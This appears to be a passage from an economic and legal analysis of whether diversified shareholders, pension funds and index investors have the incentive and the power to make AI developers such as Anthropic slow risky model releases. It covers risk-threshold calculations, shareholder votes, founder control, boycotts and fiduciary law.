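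Consider a fund with $15 billion in an AI developer and $85 billion in other assets. The developer could release a new model early, which would add 10% to its value but also some chance q of a catastrophe that halves the value of everything else. The fund gains $1.5 billion on the developer and risks losing $42.5 billion, so it should object only if

q > 1.5 / 42.5 ≈ 3.5%.

If half of the developer's gain comes from taking customers away from rivals that the fund also owns, the fund's true gain is only $0.75 billion, and the threshold falls to about 1.8%. In general, let w be the developer's share of the portfolio, g its percentage gain from the early release and h the percentage loss on everything else. The threshold is then

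wg / ((1 − w)h).

| Assumption | Added chance of catastrophe needed before the owner objects |
|---|---|
| 15% of the portfolio in the developer | 3.5 percentage points |
| The same, with half the gain taken from rivals it also owns | 1.8 points |
| The same as the first row, but the developer's shares fall to zero in the catastrophe | 2.5 points |
| The same as the first row, for an owner with a γ of 4 who lives off the portfolio | 1.1 points |
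| 1.5% of the portfolio in the developer | 0.3 points |
| Owner with nothing but the developer's shares, which fall to zero | 9.1 points |

Diversification does make owners more cautious. The founder in the last row would accept about 30 times as much added risk as the index investor in the row above, if both thought only about their shares.

But the thresholds are high. Hubinger's estimate implies about a 1% chance per year of extinction caused by the whole industry, so releasing one model a few months early seems unlikely to add 3.5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. On these numbers, the fund would let the developer go ahead even if it took the danger fairly seriously. The argument works better for ordinary index investors, who own so little of any one developer that its profits hardly matter to them.

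Competition also limits how much an owner can lower the risk. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If a rival would release a similar model soon afterwards, stopping one developer removes only part of the added risk. If stopping one developer removes half of the added risk, the first threshold in the table doubles to about 7 points.

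A fund that owned every developer could ask them all to slow down together, but it can't buy shares in some of them. OpenAI, for example, has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Antitrust law is another obstacle. In 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the largest fund managers, accusing them of using their shares in competing coal companies to cut output. Fund managers would presumably expect a similar lawsuit if they asked AI companies to slow down together.

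### Counting the owners' lives

The calculation so far treats a catastrophe as a fall in asset prices. A fund's members could also die in it.

Suppose the $100 billion fund has 250,000 members. The early release is worth $1.5 billion to them, or $6,000 each. If each member values her life at $10 million, she would accept an added chance of death of at most

6,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.06%.

If a fund counts its members' lives, its threshold is about one in 1,700, roughly a sixtieth of the threshold based on the portfolio alone. It would object to many releases that a fund counting only money would approve. Extinction barely counts in the financial calculation because nobody would be left to own the portfolio.

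The calculation should also count the lives that faster AI could save. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones found that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks of extinction if AI also lowered death rates. In the example, an early release that gave each member a 0.06% better chance of surviving a disease would cancel the added danger. A cautious owner therefore needs some reason to think that the delay prevents more deaths than it causes.

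### What shareholders have asked for

American shareholders who meet certain conditions can put a proposal to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Most such votes are advisory, so management can ignore even a majority. Companies that wanted to leave a proposal off the ballot used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission whether it agreed. In November 2025 the staff largely stopped answering, citing a lack of resources after a government shutdown.

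Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals for 2026, down from 951 a year earlier, according to EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Only about 7% of those that came to a vote won a majority, compared with 14% in 2025. Average support nevertheless rose to 27.9%, its highest level in recent years, according to Randall's *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (2026). The two figures come from different counts, but both can be correct if more proposals got moderate support and fewer won a majority.

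Votes on AI have mostly followed this pattern. In June 2026 the pension plan of the United Church of Canada asked the e-commerce company Shopify to promise to respect human rights when it uses AI. The board called the proposal a "solution in search of a problem", and 86.14% of the votes went against it, according to BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026). But Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has at least 40% of the votes. The group that filed the proposal estimates that 26.7% of independent shareholders supported it, almost twice the 13.9% support in the official count.

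Investors' requests for information have won more support at companies without a controlling shareholder. In 2024, about 37% of votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix supported a union federation's request for a report on the company's use of AI.

Investors can sometimes get results by negotiating, without a vote. A Quebec investor group, MÉDAC, asked 14 Canadian companies to sign their government's voluntary AI code. Shareholders voted the proposal down at nine of them, but MÉDAC withdrew some of its other proposals after talking to the companies.

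Investors managing $1.15 trillion have also pressed Alphabet, Google's parent company, to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services, and Norway's oil fund backed them (Nolan, 2026, *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). Alphabet's two founders hold about half of its votes, so even the world's largest sovereign wealth fund can do little more than embarrass the company.

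None of these proposals asked a developer to slow down or to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that AI may pose existential risks to society. But the SOC proposals it describes at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle ask how much the companies will earn from their AI spending. A pension fund can defend a question about returns more easily than one about existential risk, and can perhaps win votes for it more easily too.

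Shareholders can lose a vote even when their concerns are justified. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* recounts that Meta had for years resisted shareholders who tried to raise the issue at annual meetings. Listening earlier might have saved the owners much of that money. The comparison with AI safety is imperfect, since lawsuits over children's safety came in time to vindicate the critics.

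### Voting at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the vote, including on shareholder proposals, so buyers of the public shares have almost no power. Anthropic warns them in the prospectus that they can't change the result "regardless of how they vote". Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven founders decide how to vote their special share.

The founders own ordinary shares as well. After the offering each had another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together the seven can cast about

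50.1% + 7 × 1.6% = 61.3%

of the votes. If they all opposed a proposal and every other shareholder in the world supported it, it would get less than 39%.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors, can also remove them. Anthropic designed it to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, chosen for experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees could in principle replace directors who ignored a serious danger, which public shareholders can't do.

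thezvi doubts that they would be much of a check. On his reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can overrule the trust together, and the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees would also have to rely on the company for most of what they know about its models. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

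Founder control isn't necessarily bad for an investor who worries about extinction. It blocks cautious pension funds, but it also blocks shareholders who want faster releases and higher profits, and there may be many more of those. Most of the analysts reporters interviewed before the offering weren't worried about extinction. If every share had an equal vote, the majority might well tell Anthropic to speed up.

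According to the prospectus, Anthropic may make decisions that conflict with shareholders' short-, medium- or long-term financial interests. Whether this makes the company safer depends on how the founders use that freedom. Their wealth is concentrated in one stock, which on financial grounds alone would make them the least cautious owners in the table above. But they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, and a catastrophe would harm them along with everyone else. They have also said that slowing frontier AI development as a whole requires other companies to slow down too.

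### Refusing to buy

AkademikerPension, a Danish pension fund with $25 billion, refused to buy shares in SpaceX, xAI's owner. Its investment chief, Anders Schelde, called the shares "grossly overvalued" and the company's governance catastrophic, according to Schwartzkopff's *Danish pension fund blacklists SpaceX over 'catastrophic governance'*. He expected Elon Musk to control about 80% of the votes while serving as chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman. The fund excluded SpaceX even from the part of its portfolio that tracks an index.

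Fear of AI wasn't among the fund's reasons for refusing. Schelde said OpenAI would probably enter the fund's index portfolio after listing. The refusal shows that an index investor can leave out a company it objects to, but not whether pension funds would do so over catastrophic risk.

New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, came closer to that when he asked Anthropic to postpone its listing until it had dealt with safety and security concerns, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. He oversees pension funds with $330 billion and more than 750,000 beneficiaries. The funds had only about $7 million exposed to Anthropic at the time, but Levine's office pointed out that they would automatically become long-term owners once the company joined the index they track. Anthropic went ahead with the offering.

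Refusing to buy could still hurt a developer if it made money more expensive to raise. Suppose a fraction f of all investors, weighted by wealth, won't hold the shares. Everyone else must then hold more of them than they would like, and will want a higher return for the extra risk. A rough estimate of the increase is

γ × w × σ² × f / (1 − f),

where w is the company's share of the world market and σ is the volatility of its shares that is unrelated to the rest of the market. For a company the size of Anthropic, take w as 1.5%, σ as 40% and γ as 4. If 10% of the world's investors boycotted it, the return that others demand would rise by about 0.11 percentage points a year. If only New York City's funds did so, at about 0.3% of a $120 trillion market, the increase would be 0.003 points.

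A rise of 0.11 points lowers the price of a share by between 3% and 10%, depending on how far away its profits are. In Anthropic's offering, a 10% lower price would have cost the sellers about $9 billion, but Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand and could have built the same models anyway. *The Impact of Impact Investing*, by Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, similarly estimates that ethical investors' refusal to own certain companies has changed those companies' cost of capital too little to affect their decisions. Berk and van Binsbergen advise such investors to keep their shares and use their votes, which is good advice for most companies but much less useful at one where seven people control the result of the vote.

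An investor who turns down a private funding round withholds money the company would have spent, but selling shares on the stock exchange only transfers them to another investor. Refusing to invest probably did the most good in the years when AI developers needed outside money to survive.

### What the law lets owners consider

Pension trustees can't vote based only on what their members fear. American law requires trustees of private pension plans to act solely in members' interest and for the purpose of providing their benefits, which the Supreme Court held in 2014 are financial. State law governs public funds such as New York City's and usually imposes similar duties.

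A trustee could therefore defend a vote to slow a developer by showing that a catastrophe would damage the rest of the portfolio. Her defense would be weaker if she argued that her members wanted to survive. The law favors the financial calculation, which has the 3.5-point threshold, over the one based on survival, which has the 0.06-point threshold, although almost any member would consider survival more important.

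A developer's directors have even less reason to consider a universal owner's other holdings. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a diversified shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm Meta does to the rest of its shareholders' portfolios. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case. It held that a company's directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that company.

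Directors of public benefit corporations such as Anthropic must balance profit against other interests. Delaware law lets investors with as little as $2 million of a listed company's shares sue over how directors strike that balance. Members of the public can't sue on this ground. New York City's funds could probably meet the $2 million threshold easily. But the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could have approved. A developer with pages of safety tests could usually show that its directors had done so.

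Suing is much harder for SpaceX's shareholders. The company is incorporated in Texas, where investors may need 3% of the shares to bring certain claims on its behalf, according to The Tech Portal's *SpaceX blacklisted by European pension fund over Musk’s dominance and voting power* (2026). At a valuation of $1.8 trillion, 3% would cost $54 billion, or about a sixth of New York City's pension fund assets.
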